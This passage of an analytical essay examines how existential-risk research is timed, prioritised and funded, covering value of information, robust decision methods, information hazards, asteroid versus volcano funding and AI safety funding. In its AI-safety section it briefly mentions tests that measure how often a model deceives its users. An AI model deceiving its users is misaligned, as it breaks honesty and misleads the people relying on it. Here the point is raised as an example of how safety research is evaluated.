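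Barrett's formula can also give value to research that doesn't change the choice of measure, although such research has no value under the standard definition. That makes sense if the findings affect how much of the measure a funder buys. Otherwise, the research doesn't reduce risk any further.

The change in the recommended measure is more useful than the dollar figures. Counting nuclear war as well as asteroids and comets changes the recommendation from the tracking programme to the food. This supports Bostrom's view that researchers should analyse many risks together. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose putting all the risks and measures into one study, then choosing the set of measures that removes the most risk within a budget. Such a study could go on forever, so Barrett sensibly proposes starting with rough ranges for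 everything and adding detail only where it could affect a decision.

Asteroid surveys may be the best example of research that was worth doing first. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, values a survey by the expected benefit of learning its results. Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, and Barrett cites a 2010 review that found none of those had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. If one had been on course to hit, governments would have had a clear reason to build a deflection system, probably years to build it, and other telescopes to confirm the orbit. Studies of most other hazards cannot give such a definite answer.

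### When to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives what he calls nearsightedness as a reason to delay some work. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that another approach mattered more, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

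Other work is more valuable early. Finding out that the field is heading in the wrong direction helps more before people have spent years going that way. Skills and well-run organisations bring benefits for longer if people build them sooner, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so extra staff cannot make up for a late start.

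Ord's argument favours some kinds of research over immediate action, but not all. The broad analysis that Bostrom recommended sets a direction for the field, so Ord would do it early. Detailed research on one distant danger can wait, unless the research has many stages or would show whether the danger is real.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that nobody knows when each risk will arrive. If a danger comes late, many people will have had time to work on it. If it comes soon, only those working now can help, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total. He applied this to AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") or in the 50 years after that ("later"). With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work on the early case, relative to the later one, is

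(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

"Relevance" accounts for nearsightedness, and "total work" means all the work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Using the median guesses of a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, he got 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, work on the early case was worth about three times as much as work on the late case, even though AI was much less likely to arrive early.

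A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. It is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which now makes the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The guesses affect the result even more than the choice of model does. Taking the least favourable guess for each term in the first model makes early work an eighth as valuable as later work, while the most favourable guesses make it about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt reasonably concluded that neither case should be ignored.

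His "soon" period ends in 2035, and transformative AI by then now looks far more likely than his colleagues thought. Ord's median date for it is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. If the other guesses still held, even the second model would favour the early case once it was more than a third as likely as the later one. But those guesses are also out of date, because AI safety has received far more money and attention since 2015.

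Forethought's essay argues that experts probably won't agree on a date until the events are upon them, so waiting for agreement would not help. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord compares the problem to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan, which it can make now. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would not be finished in time for an early eruption.

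The same reasoning applies to slow research. If transformative AI would make a five-year project useless, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that the AI arrives first, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the earlier example, the 70% study would still be worth 1.14 units, slightly better than choosing A at once, provided it cost less than about 12% of the budget. Ord thinks some long projects could do 10 or 100 times as much good as short ones, in which case even losing 50% of their expected value would matter little. He wants different people to prepare for different AI arrival dates, so that nobody has to prepare for all of them.

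A donor can also invest the money and decide later. Ord notes that money in ordinary investments might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* lists some of what such a donor would need to know, including how likely someone is to seize the money and whether the people who later decide how to spend it would spend it well.

### Choosing without waiting for probabilities

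Some planners think the decision should not depend on probabilities that nobody can supply. They work under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They look instead for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many assumptions.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed this approach for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the future will bring. Many of the resulting plans are adaptive, so people can change them as they learn more.

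David Thorstad describes the method in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. Analysts test several policies, such as different designs for a flood wall, against many possible futures. They use the results to think of better policies and to find futures that would expose important differences between the policies. They repeat this until they understand the trade-offs.

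Climate researchers already use the method. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to several models of the climate and economy without giving each model a probability, and finds that seeking robustness leads to faster emissions cuts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the method as an option for AI developers deciding whether to release, delay or restrict a system, partly because ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify.

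"Robust" can mean several things. Under the max-min rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst result is best. Under min-max regret, they measure how far each option falls short of the best choice in each future, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The two rules lead to different choices between measures A and B.

| | Risk removed if B works | Risk removed if B backfires | Worst result | Largest regret |
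|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Measure B | 5 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Max-min chooses A and min-max regret chooses B. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such methods in climate economics, finds that max-min is often too conservative and that no method gives policymakers a single robust answer. Max-min is even less useful for existential risk. No action can rule out extinction, so Bostrom points out that following max-min would mean choosing whatever is best if the world is about to end.

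Min-max regret depends on which futures the analysts include. If they add one, however improbable, in which B backfires and adds 4 units of risk, B's largest regret rises to 5 and the rule switches to A. A critic of B could therefore get it rejected just by imagining a worse future. In the interview, Ord says one common mistake in planning for AI is choosing a plan to minimise regret when another would do more good.

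Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two further problems in *Tough enough?*. First, some measures of robustness seem to implicitly reintroduce probabilities. For example, an analyst who prefers the option that succeeds in most of the listed futures is treating those futures as about equally likely. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. A planner could answer that nobody can identify the best one, but would still have to say what counts as acceptable. A would always meet a standard of removing at least half a unit of risk, but never a standard of removing 2 units.

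The method is therefore better for improving plans than for choosing between them. An analyst who tests a food reserve against many futures may find that it fails whenever ports close, and can then add local stores. This still requires research, but of a different kind, because nobody needs to know how often ports will close. The method cannot remove cluelessness, since no list of futures includes side effects that nobody can trace. Robust options can also be expensive. Barrett's food stocks would help against all three hazards in his example, but they would cost 240 times as much as the asteroid programme.

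### Research that creates danger

The value-of-information calculation assumes that learning something does no harm. Bostrom compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. Someone might eventually draw a black ball, a discovery that makes it easy to cause enormous harm and has no feasible defence. Nuclear weapons could have been like this if they had not required rare and expensive material.

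An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. A health agency choosing vaccines for a deliberate pandemic may need a list of the worst pathogens, but an attacker could use the same list. Research on frost-resistant crops carries almost no such risk.

Even a small chance of a dangerous discovery can cancel the benefit of a study. If the 70% study costs a tenth of the budget, the funder can expect to remove about 1.28 units of risk, or 0.28 more than by choosing A at once. A 5% chance of a finding that adds 6 units of risk would add 0.3 units on average, which is more than the study's benefit, so the funder would do better without it.

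Keeping the results secret reduces the danger but makes it harder for outsiders to check them, so people have less reason to believe them. A funder can sometimes avoid this problem by funding research on defences that work against many threats. Tests of protective equipment, for instance, do not require anyone to design a new pathogen.

Research can lead to bad decisions even if it reveals no dangerous method. Bostrom warned that people could use talk of speculative risks to justify military aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk. Researchers therefore have a reason to publish the uncertainty along with their estimates, although politicians seeking to justify such measures may ignore the uncertainty.

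### Whether AI makes research worth waiting for

In 2014 Ord gave another reason to delay specific research: later tools might make it easier. AI has since become such a tool, but it speeds up some stages of research more than others. As reading, modelling and thinking of hypotheses get faster, later stages such as testing and checking are likely to become the bottleneck.

Much of the uncertainty about mitigation is in those later stages. A study of smoke from burning cities, for example, might need ten months of reading and modelling and 14 months of experiments. If AI made the reading and modelling ten times faster, the whole study would still take 15 months instead of 24. AI should help much more with finding and combining scattered research, or with testing a plan against thousands of simulated futures, but it cannot shorten the growing season a crop experiment needs.

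*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) warns that organisations may trust AI too much on large, uncertain decisions, because mistakes in such advice are hard to detect. They may then check the advice less and rely on it more, and if they use similar systems, they may all make the same mistake. AI has improved greatly since 2024, but nobody can check even a very capable system's forecast of extinction against the outcome. AI advice on testable questions, such as how much smoke a burning building produces, deserves more trust.

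Some donors may want to save their money until AI can do far more of the research. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Saving some of the money for this could be worthwhile, since a donor might then get years of research done in weeks. But Ord warns that AI may speed up work on making AI more powerful more than work on making it safe, which would leave less time to use the findings.

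Cheaper research does not prevent the losses caused by delay. In the example with measures A and B, even a free study that was right 70% of the time would be worth waiting for only if the delay lost less than about 30% of the benefit. Cheap analysis is a good reason to do more of it while acting, and to start slow experiments now, because if AI can soon do the analysis in days, a lack of measurements will hold it up.

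## How the three limits reinforce one another

Somebody has to pay for slow experiments, and funders usually want to know in advance what their money will achieve. With an existential risk, nobody can tell them until researchers have done the work. The three limits can therefore form a circle:

- Without estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, or how much a measure would help, it is hard to justify spending money.
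- Without money, there is little research.
- Without research, there are no good estimates.

Annual spending on asteroid defence and AI safety grew from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions in each field, so limits on understanding, research and funding must not always keep one another in place. If they did, nobody could have started work in either field.

### From estimates to money

Before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became the field's largest funder, its staff admitted in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) that they did not understand well how far extra money would lower the risk and knew of no reliable estimate of the overall danger. For natural catastrophes, they estimated a chance of roughly one in a million per century, based on five mass extinctions in about 540 million years of the fossil record, but they could easily believe that the true figure was ten or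 a hundred times higher or lower.

The admission covered only groups that work on catastrophic risk in general, and the staff thought they understood work on single hazards somewhat better. They had also looked only briefly, mainly by talking to two researchers, Carl Shulman and Seth Baum. Still, Open Philanthropy went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on these risks. The lack of estimates may have slowed the foundation, which had few people to persuade, but did not stop it.

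Governments have many more people to persuade. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and charities. A United Nations specialist in health security said that when a health ministry requests money to prepare for emergencies, treasury officials ask "what's the return on that investment?", and the ministry struggles to answer because budget officials have no standard definition of preparedness. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States find it very hard to get steady funding because politicians treat each emergency as an unpredictable, one-off event.

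Other interviewees blamed obstacles that no estimate would remove, such as rivalry between states and lack of time. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another had obtained money without an estimate, by helping a congressional staff member change a few words in a directive. The change sent a significant sum to ethics research on a catastrophic risk, although the member of Congress didn't understand the issue or care much about it.

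Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and do not claim that their sample represents policymakers in general. They do, however, point to climate change as a case where senior officials have long accepted the science and still do not act decisively. A good estimate helps an official defend a budget against rival claims, but it does not guarantee funding, and work can be funded without one.

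### From money to research, and from research to estimates

Lack of money holds back research most when the work needs instruments. According to the University of Cambridge, only 27% of volcanic eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of the data reached the global database on volcanic unrest. Theoretical work costs much less. The Future of Humanity Institute, which wrote some of the field's central papers, had a budget of about $1.1 million a year when Open Philanthropy looked at it in 2014.

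Research produces better estimates when past events have left physical traces. By studying sulphur in ancient ice, scientists found that eruptions ten to a hundred times larger than the one in Tonga in 2022 happen about once every 625 years, twice as often as they had thought. Studies of nuclear war have not improved estimates of its likelihood in the same way. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates for this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. Leaders can raise or lower the risk within days, so much of this uncertainty would remain even with a perfect record of past crises.

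Shulman also pointed out to Open Philanthropy that people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it, so published estimates are probably too high on average. A treasury official who knows this has a reason to discount all of them, including the careful ones.

A simple calculation shows why the strength of each step matters. Suppose funders permanently cut their spending by 10%, and that this has the following effects:

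- Research falls by 0.8 times as much as funding, or 8%.
- The quality of the evidence falls by half as much as research, or 4%.
- Funding then falls by a further 0.3 times as much as the evidence, or 1.2%.

Each cycle adds a cut 0.12 times the size of the previous one, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. An initial cut of 10% therefore grows to 10% ÷ (1 − 0.12), or about 11.4%. If all three numbers were 0.9, the total would be about 37%.

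Nobody has measured these numbers, but most hazards have at least one weak step, which would make the circle a smaller obstacle than it first appears. The same weakness also limits how much further work a new grant can lead to. A donor who pays for a study hoping that a government will fund the next one needs a separate plan for persuading the government.

### Catastrophes that nobody has seen

Ordinary disasters interrupt the cycle in which limits of understanding, research and funding reinforce one another. Within a few weeks, a flood gives researchers data, shows officials what the damage costs and makes voters demand protection. Global catastrophes are too rare to have this effect, and after an existential catastrophe it would be too late to use the lessons.

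Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives this problem its name. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, but they can learn from the damage and agree on rules. In the tragedy of the uncommons, people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks because they have no such experience. Wiener identifies three causes:

- The unavailability heuristic: people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and they cannot recall any.
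- Mass numbing: people's concern does not keep growing with the number of deaths, so a billion may feel little worse than a million.
- Underdeterrence: the threat of punishment does little to restrain people who create the risk, since a catastrophe might leave no court to punish them.

Wiener thinks the best reason for precaution is that we can't learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. Doctors may be unsure whether a new drug has side effects, but they can watch the first patients and withdraw the drug if it harms them, whereas nobody can correct a policy after extinction. Wiener also warns that a careless precaution could cause a different catastrophe, for example if somebody misused an asteroid deflector.

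Some evidence from smaller disasters suggests that people prepare mainly for what they have already experienced. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compares 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same place. Risk management generally reduced the damage. But when the second event was much more hazardous than the first, the damage was almost always greater, partly because engineers had built the levees and reservoirs for smaller events. In two such cases the damage fell, after better governance and heavy investment. This fits Wiener's account, although a much bigger flood would do more damage even if people had judged the risk correctly.

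A disaster can also misdirect funding. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, reports that people often ignore rare events before they happen and overestimate the risk of similar ones afterwards. COVID-19 probably drew existential risk researchers towards pandemics in this way. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after something happened.

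The legal scholar Richard Posner explains this slightly differently. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his work, he thinks people can easily picture these catastrophes because they have seen many in films. But they have no record of how often such events happen, and without one they find it hard to take the danger seriously. If Posner is right, better estimates should help more than vivid warnings. The history of asteroid defence gives some support for his view. Two popular films about asteroids and comets hitting the Earth came out in 1998, the year NASA began its first sustained search, but the search budget stayed at about $4 million a year for the next decade.

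### Why money goes where people can count results

The gap between hazards can also widen because researchers prefer questions they can answer and funders prefer to renew grants that have produced results. Each result makes the next grant easier to justify. Two equally serious risks can therefore end up with very different budgets just because one was easier to measure at the start.

Willis and colleagues found that the evidence differs greatly between risks. Asteroid researchers have a geological record of past impacts and telescope observations of asteroids. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence on pandemics from laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks. For AI, there is little data on the likelihood or consequences of a catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it.

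Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans for a risk when adequate evidence supports the assessment. This protects taxpayers from paying for speculation, but on its own it would put asteroids ahead of engineered pathogens. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was more than seven times the chance that any large asteroid would strike by 2100. Willis and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also recommending more federal research, as well as planning methods for uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

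Private donors do not always favor the areas with the strongest evidence. AI safety, for example, has some of the weakest evidence and the most philanthropic money. Governments probably prefer measurable results more strongly than donors do, because officials have to defend their choices to people who do not share their concerns.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Large asteroids and large volcanic eruptions can both cool the whole planet. Lara Mani of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thinks that an asteroid 1 kilometre across would affect the climate about as much as a magnitude 7 eruption. The last such eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and lowered global temperatures by about a degree, which led to crop failures, famine and unrest.

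| | Asteroid about 1 km across | Magnitude 7 eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million years | About once in 625 years |
| Known sources | Astronomers have found most of them | Scientists have located only a handful of 97 large eruptions from the past 60,000 years |
| Prevention | NASA has moved a small asteroid | No credible method |
| Funding | $300 million for one asteroid telescope in 2026 | No coordinated global programme |

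The asteroid frequencies, from Willis and colleagues, are for objects about 300 metres and 3 kilometres across. Even the smaller asteroids hit the Earth about 160 times less often than magnitude 7 eruptions occur.

Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, complained that there was neither coordinated action nor large-scale investment to reduce the global effects of such eruptions. They have since started a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance. In *Introducing* (2025), they report that it had raised just over £92,000 in money and donated services, and was seeking £85,400 for 2026. The largest item was £35,000 for teaching schoolchildren in Indonesia how to prepare.

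This comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. Many governments run volcano observatories, so total spending on eruptions is much larger than the charity's budget. Most new asteroid money pays for finding objects much smaller than a kilometre, which could destroy a city or a region without changing the global climate. Cassidy and Mani are also asking for donations, so they have an interest in showing that their subject is neglected.

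Even so, the difference is hard to justify by the size of the risk. The University of Cambridge reports that a large eruption could cost several trillion dollars. If an eruption cost $3 trillion once every 625 years, the average loss would be $4.8 billion a year. If an asteroid did the same damage once every 100,000 years, the average would be $30 million. A programme that cut the damage from eruptions by just 1% would be worth $48 million a year, but nobody has shown that monitoring or food stores would achieve even that.

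The frequency of large eruptions is far better known than the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Ord put the existential risk from volcanoes at about a hundred times that from asteroids and comets combined. A lack of risk estimates therefore cannot explain the difference in funding. Volcanologists do, however, lack a way to measure progress. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path for a century ahead, and NASA can tell Congress what percentage of asteroids it has found.

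Volcanoes give much less warning. In *Introducing*, Cassidy and Mani write that about 90% of magnitude 6 eruptions came after at least a century of quiet. Scientists have never monitored a volcano before a magnitude 7 eruption. In reply to a reader, Cassidy suggested that a good network of instruments could forecast an eruption days or weeks ahead, but that its size would still be hard to predict. That would be enough time to evacuate people nearby, but not to grow extra food for everyone else.

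### How asteroid defence got its money

The asteroid programme grew for reasons other than better evidence about asteroids. In 1994 astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Congress asked for a search for asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 2005 it required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) points out that Congress attached no money to the 2005 requirement. For the next five years the search cost less than NASA headquarters staff spent on travel. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40% of the objects.

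Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, looked for the reasons NASA gave when it asked for more funding.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget | What helped to win the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | – |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
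| 2019 | $157 million | DART, the mission that later tested deflection |

In 2010 the White House cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and made an asteroid one of the new destinations. NASA then needed to find suitable asteroids, and stated this need in its budget request. DART had a different sponsor in Congress, which began paying for it before NASA had formally proposed it. A laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to manage.

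Dreier infers these motives from timing and the wording of budget documents, so he could be giving too much weight to politics. A National Research Council report in early 2010 also set out what larger budgets could achieve. But he argues convincingly against one obvious alternative explanation, that the White House asked to double the search budget because a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured many people. The White House had already settled its request by then.

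In 2019 NASA spent $98 million of the $157 million on DART and the rest on observations. The telescope best suited to finding asteroids had repeatedly lost competitions against purely scientific missions. NASA therefore paid for a deflection test while most of the search remained unfinished, even though an asteroid has to be found before it can be deflected.

Once planetary defence had its own budget line, it no longer had to be justified by another purpose. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cancel two missions to Venus but requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A congressional committee's bill for 2027 includes another $283.7 million, AGU (2026) reports. Teams on other missions have begun to use planetary defence as a justification too. Dani Mendoza DellaGiustina,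 who leads a NASA mission, told the Arizona Daily Star that the mission's uses for planetary defence had helped save it from cuts.

Volcanologists could copy part of this with the dedicated monitoring satellite they have wanted for more than twenty years. It would suit space agencies that already observe the Earth, give laboratories and contractors a reason to lobby for it, and help with the smaller eruptions that happen every year. Baum told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that preparing for catastrophes is politically easier when the same measures help with common disasters. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees similarly warned that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders.

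Other parts would be harder to copy. The United States can search the whole sky by itself, but the volcanoes that need instruments are in many countries, some of them poor. Seismometers also have to be maintained forever, whereas an asteroid survey can eventually be nearly complete. A donor can't arrange for a government to cancel a Moon programme, but could pay for a satellite design and budget to be prepared now, so that they are ready when a larger programme needs a new purpose.

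### AI: money before agreement

Funding for AI safety grew without a disaster to prompt it or an agreed estimate of the risk. In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety, and in the same year Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". The 2022 forecasting tournament had not settled the question either.

The main reason is probably that a few very wealthy donors were willing to act on rough guesses and did not have to convince a treasury. They also had researchers to fund. Jehn and colleagues found that papers on AI share many references with the field's founding texts, and think this is because many early scholars were already interested in advanced AI.

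Funding has paid for research that has helped show how AI systems behave, but this research has not produced agreement about the size of the risk. A team can measure how often a model deceives its users in a test, and whether a new training method reduces that rate. To learn how much the method reduces the risk of extinction, a funder also has to know how much of that risk involves this kind of deception and how well the method would work on much more capable systems.

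Suppose a method halves the rate of deception in tests. If this kind of deception accounts for 40% of the total risk and the method would remove a quarter of that risk in future systems, the total falls by 10%. If it accounts for only 5% and the method would remove a twentieth of that, the total falls by 0.25%. The method is 40 times more valuable in the first case, although the test result is the same in both. Funders who reward clear results may therefore favour whatever is easiest to test, even within a field that grew without good estimates.

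For AI, then, the three limits no longer keep work from starting, because money is available. The harder problems now are finding enough people and good projects to use the money, and telling which projects reduce the risk. This is still better than having no money, since researchers can at least try several approaches. It also shows that funders of work on other hazards need not wait for experts to agree, provided they can accept being wrong.

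### Attempts to supply the missing estimates

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to require the U.S. government to estimate catastrophic and existential risks. The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report within a year, and then every ten years, on the risk of catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years. The reports must include expert estimates of the combined risk and, where feasible and credible, of each major threat. They must also explain what prevents a better assessment and whether research or money could help.

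The Act also requires officials to plan how to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that destroys several kinds of infrastructure for a long time. Under notes in the U.S. Code, the Federal Emergency Management Agency must test the plan in an exercise within a year of its completion, and the government must recommend further action to Congress.

The department asked RAND for the first assessment, which became the report by Willis and colleagues. It was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They gave frequencies for asteroids and supereruptions, a very wide range for nuclear war and no figure for AI. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade,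 mainly because of human activities.

An official comparison of what people know about six hazards, and what they could do about each, is more useful than the single number some readers in Congress may have wanted. A number for AI would have hidden how little evidence supported it. For supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption and only theoretical, untested ideas for containing its effects on the atmosphere, but they listed warnings and evacuation as ways to reduce the harm. An official can use these findings to decide which research to request.

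The assessment has done less to solve the funding problem. The Act orders reports and plans but creates no research programme, so others would have to fund the federal research agenda that Willis and colleagues recommended. Asteroid defence was in a similar position after 2005, with a legal duty and almost no budget. The ten-year interval is also far too long for AI, because a report due at the end of 2033 could arrive after the systems that most needed assessing.

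The United Nations disaster risk office has mostly changed what people pay attention to. It helped commission Sundaram and Mani's review of existential risk, and its 2025 global assessment featured a policy brief from Cassidy and Mani's charity. *The Global Volcano Risk Alliance Charity* states that the office rates volcanic eruptions among its top five hazards for their potential to escalate.

Volcanoes have also gained a place in Early Warnings for All, a UN effort to warn everyone of dangerous events. The Group on Earth Observations (2025) credits this to a workshop held in Geneva that year. *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, lists the workshop's recommendations, which include stronger representation for volcanologists at the United Nations to attract support and funding. The experts still had to ask for this, which suggests that recognition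 has come faster than money. *Assessing systemic risk response to globally disruptive volcanic eruptions*, a 2025 conference abstract, still asks who would coordinate a response to a global volcanic crisis and what funding it would need.

The regular assessments that Jehn and colleagues propose, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, could make estimates harder for governments to ignore. Scientists assess published studies for the climate panel, which does no research of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. A finance ministry cannot easily dismiss the result as a fringe opinion, because its own government has agreed to the wording.

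The climate panel has influenced governments, but only to a point. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, two years after the panel's first report, but global emissions kept rising for decades. A panel on catastrophic risk would have far fewer studies of mitigation to assess, so its first report might be most useful as a list of the missing studies, with a rough cost for each.

No such body yet covers catastrophic risk as a whole. The UN's panel on nuclear war will report in 2027, and the General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Panels on single hazards can draw on specialists and answer narrower questions, which makes agreement more likely. But if each panel uses its own definitions and time periods, a government cannot compare the hazards. With little extra work, the panels could agree to report the chance of the same level of harm over the same period,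 and to rate the strength of their evidence on one scale.
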